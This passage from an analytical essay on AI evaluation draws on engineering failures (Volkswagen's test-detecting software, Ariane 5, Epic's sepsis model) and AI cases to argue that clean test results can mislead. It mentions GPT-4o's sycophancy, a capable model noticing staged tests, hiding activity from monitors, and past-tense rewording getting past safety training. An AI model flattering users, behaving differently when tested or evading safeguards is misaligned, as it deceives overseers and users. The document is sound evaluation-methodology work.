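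The supplier tested Ariane 5's guidance unit under environmental conditions beyond those expected in flight, and the project simulated many complete flights, including abnormal ones. Those simulations used software models in place of the real guidance units. The engineers had planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals, but they dropped the plan in 1992, partly because the signals would not have been precise enough and partly because they regarded the units as already qualified. No one had tested a unit by itself on the Ariane 5 trajectory either, because the partners in the project had agreed to leave that trajectory out of the unit's specification.

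After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the trajectory from the flight, and it failed in the same way. The Lions report concludes that a similar test before launch would have exposed the fault. The successful Ariane 4 flights were good evidence that the software worked in Ariane 4's conditions, but it was reused on the false assumption that Ariane 5 would stay within those conditions.

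### Volkswagen's diesel cars

The American test for car exhaust takes place indoors. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a published pattern of speeds, and instruments measure the pollution. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, and regulators let the company sell them as meeting strict limits on nitrogen oxides.

In *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) used portable instruments to measure emissions from three diesel cars on the road in California. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, had met the emissions limit in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The engines were already warm at the start of these drives, which should have lowered emissions. The third car stayed within the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit in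 the hills. Thompson and colleagues had no explanation for the gap between laboratory and road results, and they warned against generalising from three cars.

In the statement of facts attached to its *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* with the Department of Justice, Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges and admitted that its engineers had realised in about 2006 that they could not build a diesel engine that met the new emissions limits and still sold well. So they wrote software that recognised the published speed patterns used in testing. The car ran its emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them at other times.

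The detection was not perfect. In 2012 parts began to break in some customers' cars, and engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on ordinary roads, which strained the exhaust system. They improved the detection by also checking for movement of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in cars already on the road and told owners and regulators that the update was an improvement.

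California's regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year after the road measurements, and its engineers gave them false explanations. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the regulators that the cars behaved differently on rollers. According to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty & Pay $4.3 Billion*, the scheme covered about 590,000 cars in the United States.

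Regulators had inferred from the laboratory results that the cars would run cleanly on the road, which assumed that a car behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Because that assumption was false, repeating the test could only produce more passes. Detecting a test required only recognizing a known speed pattern and, later, a motionless steering wheel. But people built this detection in on purpose, so the case is not evidence that a machine will develop it by itself.

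### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill within days, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, offered them a model that scored a patient's risk of sepsis from their record, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was far simpler than a chatbot. It was a regression, a formula that adds up weighted items from the record. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that Epic had built and checked it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

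Researchers usually grade such a score by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. Epic had reported AUCs from 0.76 to 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got 0.63.

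Epic replied that a higher alert threshold would have suited doctors and nurses better, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cases. It can't raise the AUC from 0.63 to Epic's own figures, because the AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds.

One reason for the gap is that hospitals have different patients. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses at once. The model's weights were fixed, so it could not adapt to these differences. Michigan's figure was not typical of every hospital either. For outside checks of the same version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation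 of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, which matches Epic's best result.

Epic also identified sepsis differently, using billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used a clinical definition. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. Some of the gap between the two results may therefore come from the different definitions rather than from differences between the patients.

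Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it trains on each hospital's own data and uses an international clinical definition of sepsis, so it addresses both problems. It did much better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which followed 227,091 hospital stays at four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The study still found large differences between institutions and many false alarms, and advised each hospital to check the model on its own patients before relying on it.

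### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. This tendency to tell people what they want to hear is called sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, the company wrote that the updated model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

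Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its usual checks. The results of its offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. It also ran safety evaluations and gave the new model to a small share of users, comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new model seemed to like it. A few of the staff who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results than to these impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

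None of the offline evaluations for the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems, but had not yet made that work part of its release process. The user trial couldn't make up for this, because it measured whether people liked the model, and people often like being agreed with.

The training made this worse because the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had weakened an older reward that had kept sycophancy in check. So the training had pushed the model towards answers that please people, and the company then tested it partly by checking whether users liked its answers. The Mark 14's depth recorder had the same defect, because it shared an error with the depth mechanism it was supposed to check.

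The trial matched real use very closely, since real customers talked to the real product about whatever they liked. It failed because OpenAI took users' approval as a sign of good behaviour, when their approval of this model partly reflected its sycophancy. OpenAI said afterwards that it would add evaluations for sycophancy and give more weight to testers' impressions, even when test results look good.

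### The faults in serving Claude

A model can also get worse after release without any change to its weights. In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had gotten worse. Some suspected that the company was secretly serving a weaker model to save money. Anthropic denied this. Its report that September, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, traced the problem to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

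The first fault sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer documents. It began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made the fault much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used the programming tool Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. After one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next requests were likely to go there too, so some people had worse service than the overall percentage suggests.

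The other two faults affected how the system picks each word. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and other software then selects one. On some servers, a faulty setting occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense, so a Thai or Chinese character might appear in the middle of an English answer. The other fault began when a change to the selection code exposed a bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular type of chip. The bug sometimes made the system ignore the most probable token, depending on details such as how many requests the chip was handling together.

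Anthropic had benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it normally tried changes on a small group of users first, but it admitted that its evaluations had not detected the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so an occasional wrong token had little effect on a benchmark score. The three faults also overlapped in time and produced different symptoms on different hardware, which made the complaints look random. The company's privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

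The earlier test results may have been accurate for the system Anthropic evaluated, but customers were no longer getting that system. Anthropic responded by planning more sensitive evaluations and by running them continuously on the servers that customers use.

Both AI companies were describing their own mistakes, and outsiders cannot check most of the details. But their main claim, that their evaluations missed something ordinary users could see, is fairly believable because neither company had much to gain from saying so.

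### Six premises that failed

Each case illustrates one broken premise especially well.

| What was wrong | Case | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| The test object differed | Mark 14 torpedo | Lighter head, no live exploder |
| The environment differed | Ariane 5 | Horizontal speed built up five times faster than on Ariane 4 |
| The object detected the test | Volkswagen diesels | Software recognised the published speed pattern |
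| The population differed | Epic sepsis model | Other hospitals had other kinds of patients |
| The wrong thing was measured | GPT-4o update | Approval by users, with no measure of sycophancy |
| The served system differed | Claude in 2025 | Faults in routing and in selecting tokens |

The categories overlap. The Mark 14's magnetic exploder was also used in a new environment, the Pacific, and Epic's billing codes were both the wrong measure and a product of particular hospitals. Sorting the cases is still useful because the remedies differ. A larger trial that asked users the same question would not have helped OpenAI, and a sycophancy test before release would not have shown Anthropic that a server was misrouting requests in August.

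The cases also involve different claims. With the torpedo and the diesel cars, people used a test to predict how the same product would behave in use. Ariane 5's guidance unit had hardly changed, but engineers had put it in a different rocket. Anthropic's customers got the same model weights, but the systems running them had changed.

### What a list of failures can show

These six failures don't show how often a passed test misleads, because they are well known only because something went wrong, and we have no count of the passes that held up. If engineers approved 10,000 products based on their tests and 50 later failed in ways the tests missed, the tests would have been a good guide 99.5% of the time, but testing would look hopeless to someone who read only about those 50.

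These cases also include some of the successes that a list of failures leaves out. Lions notes that in a project of Ariane 5's size, reviews deal successfully with "literally thousands of problems and potential failures". OpenAI had released earlier GPT-4o updates through much the same process without having to withdraw them. One of the three diesel cars mostly met the emissions standard on the road.

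In one small area, there is evidence that was not selected for showing failures. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* collected outside checks of five of Epic's models, including those that predict readmissions and missed appointments. Overall, the models did worse than Epic had reported, though results varied widely, so the sepsis model was not an isolated case. Even this evidence has a bias, since researchers may be keener to check a model they already distrust, and a lower AUC is a much less severe failure than a rocket exploding. Still, the review suggests that a developer's own figures for a medical prediction model tend to overstate how well it will perform at another hospital.

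Hindsight also makes the missing test look more obvious than it was. Before the launch, horizontal velocity was one of a huge number of differences between the two rockets, and Lions accepts that the engineers' reasons for leaving the real guidance units out of the simulations were technically valid. Historians disagree about how much to blame the Navy for its handling of the torpedo. *Damn the torpedoes*, a thesis on the Mark 14, draws on the sociology of science to argue that the Navy's denial of the problem was inevitable. The Naval Submarine League's history is less forgiving, pointing out that German and British torpedoes had run too deep in the previous war, and that other parts of the Navy were sharing equally secret work on radar with outside engineers while Newport kept to itself.

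How far people can be excused for missing these failures depends on the warnings they had. Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, but the submarine commands did not hear of it at the time. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software in 2006. American regulators had been warned too, because seven makers of truck engines had settled similar charges in 1998, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. OpenAI's testers told the company before release that something felt off. This warning is the hardest to judge, because OpenAI did not say how often testers have felt the same way about a model that turned out fine. If they feel that way about most updates, ignoring the warning was reasonable, even though the result was bad.

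In several of these cases, the test would have given the same reassuring result whether or not the fault was there. This conclusion holds despite both objections because it doesn't depend on how often tests fail. The depth recorder would have shown the right depth even for a torpedo that ran 10 feet too low. A simulation without the real guidance units would have gone smoothly with or without the faulty conversion. The emissions test could not distinguish a clean car from a Volkswagen that reduced its emissions only during testing. People could have worked this out beforehand from the design of the test if they had thought of the fault. Thinking of the fault is hard, but a list of past failures helps a little by suggesting where to look.

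Selection also works in the other direction, because a rocket that explodes gets an inquiry but a less noticeable failure may never make the list. Volkswagen sold its cars for about five years before anyone published the road measurements. The Mark 10, an older American torpedo, entered service in 1915 and also ran four feet too deep. The Navy had almost never fired torpedoes at enemy ships, so for more than 25 years hardly anyone had a reason to doubt the tests.

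## How closely must a test resemble the conditions of use?

Failures like these are a reason to make tests more representative of real use. However, no test can resemble use in every way, and people who ask for a representative test may want quite different things.

### What "representative" means

In 1895 the statistician Anders Kiaer proposed surveying part of a population instead of all of it, and some of his colleagues thought the idea dangerous. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces the word "representative" from those debates to the present and finds that it has never had a single agreed meaning. A representative sample may be typical of the population, match its proportions, or cover its full variety.

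Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model, wants a representative set of office jobs to test whether it opens confidential files. A typical set would contain ordinary jobs, such as tidying a spreadsheet. A proportionate set would match the customers' work, so if 2% of their jobs involve payroll records, 20 of the 1,000 test jobs would too. A coverage set would include every known kind of job, including those a proportionate set would probably miss because they are rare. The proportionate set is best for estimating how often Heron will misbehave overall. The coverage set is better for finding out which jobs cause trouble, but its overall failure rate is a poor estimate of Heron's failure rate in use unless the developer adjusts for how common each kind of job is.

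The developer could also run a worst-case test, which is deliberately unlike normal use. In every job, the confidential file might contain the figure Heron needs, and nobody would appear to be watching. If Heron still leaves the files alone, the developer can argue that it will do so when there is less temptation.

A proportionate sample can match the population only on characteristics that someone has thought of and recorded. Chasalow and Levy call a match on every characteristic at once the "universal representativeness ideal" and point out that it is impossible, partly because the sample would also have to match every combination of characteristics. Random selection gives some protection against mismatches on characteristics nobody thought of, though any single draw can be unlucky. It also requires a population that already exists, so Heron's developer can randomly sample last month's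 jobs but not next year's.

### Sampling situations as well as people

The psychologist Egon Brunswik demanded that researchers sample the situations in an experiment as carefully as they sample the people. He called this "representative design". *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (Hogarth, 2005) illustrates it with Brunswik's 1944 study of how well people judge sizes and distances. An associate followed one student around Berkeley for four weeks while she went about her normal life. At irregular moments, the associate asked her to estimate the size and distance of whatever she was looking at, then measured them. Brunswik had only one participant, but he had a fair sample of the things she looked at, so he could draw conclusions about her judgement in daily life.

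Hogarth contrasts this with early research on memory, in which people learned lists of nonsense syllables such as DAX and ZUC. The experiments measured something real, and other researchers could repeat them. But people outside a laboratory mostly remember things by their meaning and context, and the experimenters had deliberately chosen syllables that lacked both. Hogarth thinks this method misled psychologists for years.

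Testing an AI system resembles Brunswik's study more than an ordinary psychology experiment, because there is one subject and the results depend almost entirely on which situations the testers chose. A thousand office jobs that three engineers made up in a week are a sample of what those engineers can think of, which may differ from what customers ask for. Even a good range of jobs can mislead if testers vary one condition at a time, because in actual use conditions vary together. For example, customers who give an agent web access may also tend to give it longer jobs and check its work less often.

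Brunswik's method has its own weakness because it seldom includes rare situations. Four weeks with the student would probably not have shown how well she judged distances in a burning building. Engineers who worry about rare events therefore tend to create them deliberately.

### Birds and jet engines

Before a new jet engine can go into service in the United States, its maker must show the Federal Aviation Administration that it can swallow birds. Engineers bolt the engine to an outdoor stand, run it at high power and fire dead birds into it from a compressed-air cannon. The sociologist John Downer published a study of these tests in 2007 and retold it for general readers in *Epistemological Chicken* (2009). At that time the tests required a single 4-pound bird (8 pounds for very large engines), a volley of eight 1.5-pound birds and a volley of sixteen 3-ounce birds. The single large bird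 was allowed to wreck the engine, as long as the engine did not catch fire, throw fragments through its casing or become impossible to shut down. After the smaller birds, the engine had to keep producing at least three-quarters of its power.

Downer describes bird-strike tests as a compromise between representativeness and practicality. No two real flocks hit an engine in the same way. If the test reproduced that variety, two identical engines might get different results, and nobody could tell whether the engine or bad luck had caused a failure. So the engineers fire a fixed number of birds in neat succession. If two of them hit the same fan blade and the engine fails, the FAA may excuse the failure as unrepresentative, although two birds in a real flock could easily hit the same blade.

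The choice of bird involves a similar compromise. The FAA prefers freshly killed birds, since frozen ones may contain lumps of ice, but it specifies their weight and not their species. Engineers often use chickens, which are cheap but rarely get into jet engines outside tests. After an American Airlines engine ingested a cormorant in 2004, the airline's spokesperson attributed the heavy damage to cormorants being "chunkier, meatier" than other birds. The explanation has some merit, because engineers have found that small differences in a bird's volume or density change its "slice mass", the amount of bird that each blade cuts off.

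Critics also dispute the number of birds used in the test. One airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas, while the test used sixteen small birds. The tests Downer described did not include volleys of large birds.

The dispute over speed is harder to settle. The cannon fires the large bird at 200 knots (about 230 miles per hour), roughly the speed of an aircraft taking off or landing. Critics wanted 250 knots, the usual speed limit below 10,000 feet. Downer (2009) explains in *Watching the Watchmaker* that engines are too expensive to destroy in large numbers, so the FAA tries to make each test recreate the worst possible strike. The FAA argued that a bird at more than 200 knots would put less stress on the blade, making the test easier. The pilots' union replied that this was an unproven assumption. To find the worst strike, engineers also have to agree on which part of the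 engine is most vulnerable, which can change with the bird's weight and speed.

Downer argues that a gap always remains between a test and the world, and that engineers on both sides of these disputes end up relying on assumptions they haven't tested. He doesn't conclude that the tests are useless or that flying is dangerous, and he points out that airliner engines routinely take in birds with hardly any trouble.

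### The regress

Behind these disputes is a more general argument, which goes as follows:

1. A test result supports a claim about use only if the test resembles use in the respects that affect the outcome.
2. To know that it does, engineers must know which respects affect the outcome in use.
3. They can learn this only by watching the technology in use or by testing it.
4. Before release, they cannot watch it in use.
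5. A test can teach them what matters in use only if that test resembles use, which brings them back to the first step.

If all five steps are right, nobody can know before release that a test represents use. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, calls this the "problem of relevance" and adds that testers would have to check a potentially infinite number of respects in which the test might differ from use. The philosopher Daniel Steel describes a similar difficulty, the "extrapolator's circle", in research that uses animals to learn about humans. Researchers can apply a result from rats to people only if they know the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if they already knew enough about people to be sure of that, they would have little need to study rats.

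Steel answers that researchers can know part of how something works in the target without knowing the result they are after. If they understand the mechanism, they need to compare the two cases only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. This is a good reply to step 3, because engineers also learn about a new machine from physics and from other machines. In *Airworthiness Standards; Bird Ingestion* (2000), the FAA used this kind of knowledge to defend its choice of 200 knots. A faster bird does more damage to a stationary part. But when a bird hits a spinning blade, the bird's speed, the blade's speed and the blade's twist together determine how big a slice the blade cuts and at what angle. The damage is therefore greatest at some intermediate speed, which the FAA put at 150 to 220 knots for most large engines of conventional design. The pilots could still question the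 calculation, but they would have to find something wrong with the mechanics rather than just say that the test differs from real flight.

Field data help with step 4. Nobody has watched the new engine in service, but many people have watched older ones. The FAA based its rule on records of birds entering engines over about 90 million flights. For a twin-engine aircraft, it estimated the chance of losing power in both engines as:

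chance that both engines swallow birds × (chance that an engine which swallows a bird loses power)²

Squaring the second number assumes that the engines fail independently once both have taken in birds. This is questionable because both engines fly through the same flock at the same speed. The FAA also acknowledged that its records covered past bird populations and mostly conventional engines, and field data are most useful when the new product closely resembles the old ones.

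The remaining reply is to design the test for the worst case, so that engineers need to know only that conditions in use will be no harsher than the test. The nuclear flask's 9-metre drop worked this way, because it produced a higher peak force than the train crash. But the FAA acknowledged that its rule did not cover the worst possible combination of factors, which it considered impossible to predict and beyond what engines could survive.

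Designing a test around the worst case also goes wrong when different parts have different worst cases. On 15 January 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of Canada geese at about 2,800 feet while climbing out of New York. Both engines lost thrust, and the pilots landed on the Hudson River. In *Medium Flocking Bird Test at Climb Condition* (2023), the FAA explained that its standard test for medium-sized birds ran the engine at full take-off power. This is ideal for testing the fan blades at the front, but a fast fan throws a bird's remains outwards, away from the engine's core. During a climb, the fan turns more slowly and the aircraft flies faster, so more of the bird reaches the core. The FAA therefore added a test with a lower fan speed and a faster bird.

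Engineers may still be able to know whether a test is representative despite the regress, because they have other sources of knowledge. Downer quotes a common reply to arguments like his, that "most of our stuff works most of the time". He accepts this for most engineering, but not where failures must be extraordinarily rare. He thinks people know airliners are that safe mainly because thousands of nearly identical ones have been flying for years. A new AI model has no such record at release, and its developers understand its mechanisms far less well than engineers understand a fan blade.

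### From the test distribution to the use distribution

Let Q be the distribution of situations in the test and P the distribution of situations in use. Let h(x) be 1 if the AI system causes harm in situation x, and 0 if it does not. The rate of harm in the test is then the average of h under Q, written E_Q[h], and the rate in use is the average under P, written E_P[h].

Now suppose that the system causes harm in one set of situations, A, and nowhere else. Its rate of harm is Q(A) in the test and P(A) in use. If the testers draw n situations independently from Q, the chance that they see no harm at all is

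(1 − Q(A))ⁿ

Suppose a system fails only in situations of type A, which make up one in a million test situations. Testers who run 1,000 trials then have a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. That chance is the same whether customers meet A once in a million jobs or in nearly every job, because it depends on the distribution of test situations, Q, and not on the distribution of situations in use, P. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this argument to show that a test without failures places no upper limit on the rate of harm in use unless some further assumption links P to Q. Running more trials doesn't help, because they only give more information about Q.

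Volkswagen's diesels came close to the extreme case, in which a test completely omits the conditions of use. The laboratory test never included driving with a moving steering wheel, which makes up almost all driving on the road.

A test result can put an upper bound on the rate of harm in use if no set of situations is more than c times as common in use as in the test, or P(A) ≤ c × Q(A) for every A. The rate of harm in use is then at most c times the rate in the test, or E_P[h] ≤ c × E_Q[h]. If c is 10 and the testers are confident that the rate in the test is below 0.3%, they can be equally confident that the rate in use is below 3%. If every situation is as common in the test as in use, c is 1. No value of c works if the test leaves out some kind of situation that customers meet, so coverage matters even when the proportions are wrong.

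The replies to the regress offer other ways to link test results to use. Someone who understands the mechanism may be able to argue that harm depends on only a few features of a situation, and that the test covered all of them. Someone who relies on a worst-case test assumes that use is never harder than the test, and therefore that the rate of harm in use is no higher.

That last assumption suits dangerous-capability evaluations fairly well. Testers can switch off the safeguards and provide better tools and more computation, which usually makes a dangerous result more likely. There are exceptions. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored higher on unfamiliar games with its effort setting at "none" than at "low". It is much less clear what would make an alignment evaluation harder, because stronger temptation, vaguer instructions and longer jobs might each bring out different misbehaviour.

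### Benchmark prompts and real users

Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used collections of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, both in the words they shared (0.18 against 0.057) and in meaning, as measured with a neural network (0.19 against 0.055).

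This result is hardly surprising, since most people don't ask chatbots for help with crimes. Kaur says the real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble the actual attackers' requests they are meant to imitate. As far as she knows, no large public collection of real attacks exists. She thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the existing benchmarks. That seems right, because the most important comparison is between the benchmarks and real attacks, and nobody outside the companies can currently check it.

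Similar wording is only a rough guide to whether a model will treat two requests alike. Putting a harmful request into the past tense barely changes its wording, yet doing so got past a model's safety training. Two requests with few words in common may also get the same refusal for the same reason.

Even when the prompts are identical, people may be using a different system from the one testers evaluated. Testers usually send questions through an API, which lets one program use another, while most people use a website or an app. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the API and through the ChatGPT website. By each route, they asked every question three times with web search and three times without it, collecting 4,812 responses in total.

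| Accuracy on SafetyBench questions | API | ChatGPT website |
|---|---|---|
| Without search | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| With search | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Testing only the API without search would have overestimated the accuracy of both the website and the API with search. On the bias questions, search lowered accuracy by about four percentage points through the API and three on the website. Some of the variation was chance. Without search, two answers to the same bias question disagreed about 9% of the time when both came through the API and 10% when both came from the website. But they disagreed 13% of the time when one came from each, so the choice between API and website seems to have some effect beyond chance. With search on, only about 4% of the web pages cited for a question appeared in both the API's answers and the website's.

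Encarnación and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion about refusals, arguing that a safeguard is useless if people can defeat it by asking again. They found that the model sometimes declined a question on one attempt and answered it on another. Their argument may hold for some safeguards, but their evidence is thin. They saw only six refusals, all on the bias questions, none of which were requests for dangerous help. They also acknowledge that they studied one family of models for a short period. Their accuracy results are better evidence that the route and the search setting matter, though they used exam questions, which are not what most people type into ChatGPT.

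### Situations that nobody has seen

The hardest situations to represent are rare ones that could lead to catastrophe, such as a chance for a capable agent to do lasting damage to a power grid. A sample of past use will almost certainly contain no examples. Testers can invent some, as engineers do in bird-strike tests, but the FAA had records from tens of millions of flights to guide its choices. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so testers must guess which details matter. They also can't put a real power grid at risk, so the staged situation will never have the same consequences as the real one, and a capable model may notice the difference.

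Attackers make the problem worse because they deliberately look for weaknesses and can change P. When someone discovers a wording that defeats a safeguard and publishes it, a situation that almost never occurred in use can become common within days. A test set whose cases were in proportion to actual use in the spring may then be badly out of date by the summer, even if the system has not changed.

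Testers can't reproduce a rare catastrophe in full, but they can still test steps that it would require, such as breaking into a network or hiding an activity from a monitor. If the system can't do a step that every route to the catastrophe requires, they don't have to stage the rest. Experts in the field can debate whether the step is really necessary, which is an easier question than whether the test resembles a catastrophe.

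Engineers also use tests of parts to support claims about whole systems. Downer gives the example of aircraft components that must run for an average of a billion hours between failures. A single component would have to run for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this, so engineers install duplicates and multiply their failure probabilities. Two parts that each fail once in 10,000 flights will both fail on the same flight only once in 100 million, if their failures are independent. An AI developer might reason the same way about a model that refuses harmful requests and a classifier that blocks harmful answers. But a request worded to get past one may well get past the other, so the developer would have to test the two together, against people trying to get past both.

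## How much does a clean result show about the system that was tested?

Suppose that Heron's developer draws its test jobs at random from the jobs customers will bring, and that nobody changes Heron afterwards. The test can still mislead, because a rare failure may not come up in a limited number of trials. In this case, though, testers can calculate how much they might have missed.

### What zero failures rule out

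Let p be the chance that a system fails on any one trial. As before, the chance of a clean sheet (no failures in n independent trials) is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that a clean sheet leaves plausible, statisticians usually ask how large p can be before a clean sheet becomes less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

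p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in a 1983 article, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" By this rule, Heron's 1,000 clean office jobs mean that its rate of opening confidential files is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Its 40 failed attacks mean only that the attack success rate is below about 7%. Kaur calculates an exact bound of 0.57%, or one in 174, for the 520 prompts of AdvBench.

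The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, fewer than 5% of such tests would come out clean. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

The true rate can be anywhere below the bound. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 will get through 520 prompts without a single harmful answer 59% of the time. If someone takes that clean sheet as proof that the model is safer than one in 1,000, Kaur calls the result a false certification. Her figures for the chance of a clean sheet show how quickly the problem grows as failures become rarer:

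| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

As the top row shows, a model that fails on 1 in 100 prompts will almost certainly fail at least once in 520, so passing all 520 is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Even with 299 prompts, the chance that such a model passes them all is below 5%. Seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299 prompts, though not all of them measure harmful answers.

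By the rule of three, testers need about 3N clean trials to be 95% confident that a system will fail no more than once, on average, in its next N uses.

### How far a clean sheet should change someone's mind

A bound doesn't tell a regulator how much more confident to be after the test than before it. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio. She imagines that the model is either a worse one, with failure rate p₁, or a better one, with failure rate p₀, and divides the chance of a clean sheet from the worse model by its chance from the better one:

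Λ₀ = [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]ⁿ

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is the worse one by Λ₀ gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 means that the test has taught nobody anything. Take 520 prompts, a better model that fails half as often as the worse one, and a regulator who starts out thinking the two equally likely. Kaur's formulas then give these results:

| Assumed failure rate of the worse model | Chance that it is the worse model, after a clean sheet | The same, after exactly one failure |
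|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | 61% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 66% |

These failure rates are assumptions. Kaur says that published estimates for leading models are sparse, and nobody has measured the rates for the most catastrophic kinds of harm.

Kaur finds that a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure when the worse model's assumed failure rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below that. At an assumed rate of 1 in 100, the worse model would fail about five times in 520 prompts and the better one between two and three times, so even a result of one failure favours the better model. A clean result and a single failure favour different models only when the assumed rate is below about 0.27%. This comparison is about how often a model fails. If the question is whether a model can produce something dangerous at all, one reproducible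 example answers it and a clean result does not.

For very rare harms, testers would need more clean trials than they can produce. Suppose they can run at most 100,000 prompts and want a clean result to at least halve the odds that they have the worse model. Kaur shows that they can't achieve this if the worse model's rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Running more prompts would lower this limit, and 100,000 trials seems feasible, since OpenAI has already simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks for one model. But each tenfold reduction in the rate requires ten times as many prompts.

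How strong the evidence should be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a ratio of 0.01. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts if the worse model's rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes more prompts than showing that its failure rate is low. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, they would detect it less than a quarter of the time.

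### Related prompts and repeated answers

All of these calculations count independent trials, and test sets usually contain fewer of those than prompts. Authors often write prompts in families, by rewording one request or filling in a template. If a model refuses one member of a family, it will probably refuse the others too, so each additional member adds less information. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

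effective n = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in a family, and ρ measures how strongly results within a family agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With 25 prompts per family and a ρ of 0.1, 520 prompts provide as much information as about 153 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.57% to roughly 2%. If ρ were 1, they would provide as much as about 21. Kaur treats this as a rough correction and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

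Heron's 40 attacks raise the same problem, because they all targeted one simulated network. If Heron failed every time because it lacked one fact about that network, the developer has learned little about other networks. Similarly, an expert who tries 100 prompts in a row, adapting each to the last answer, has run only one trial, and a second trial would require someone to start again from the beginning.

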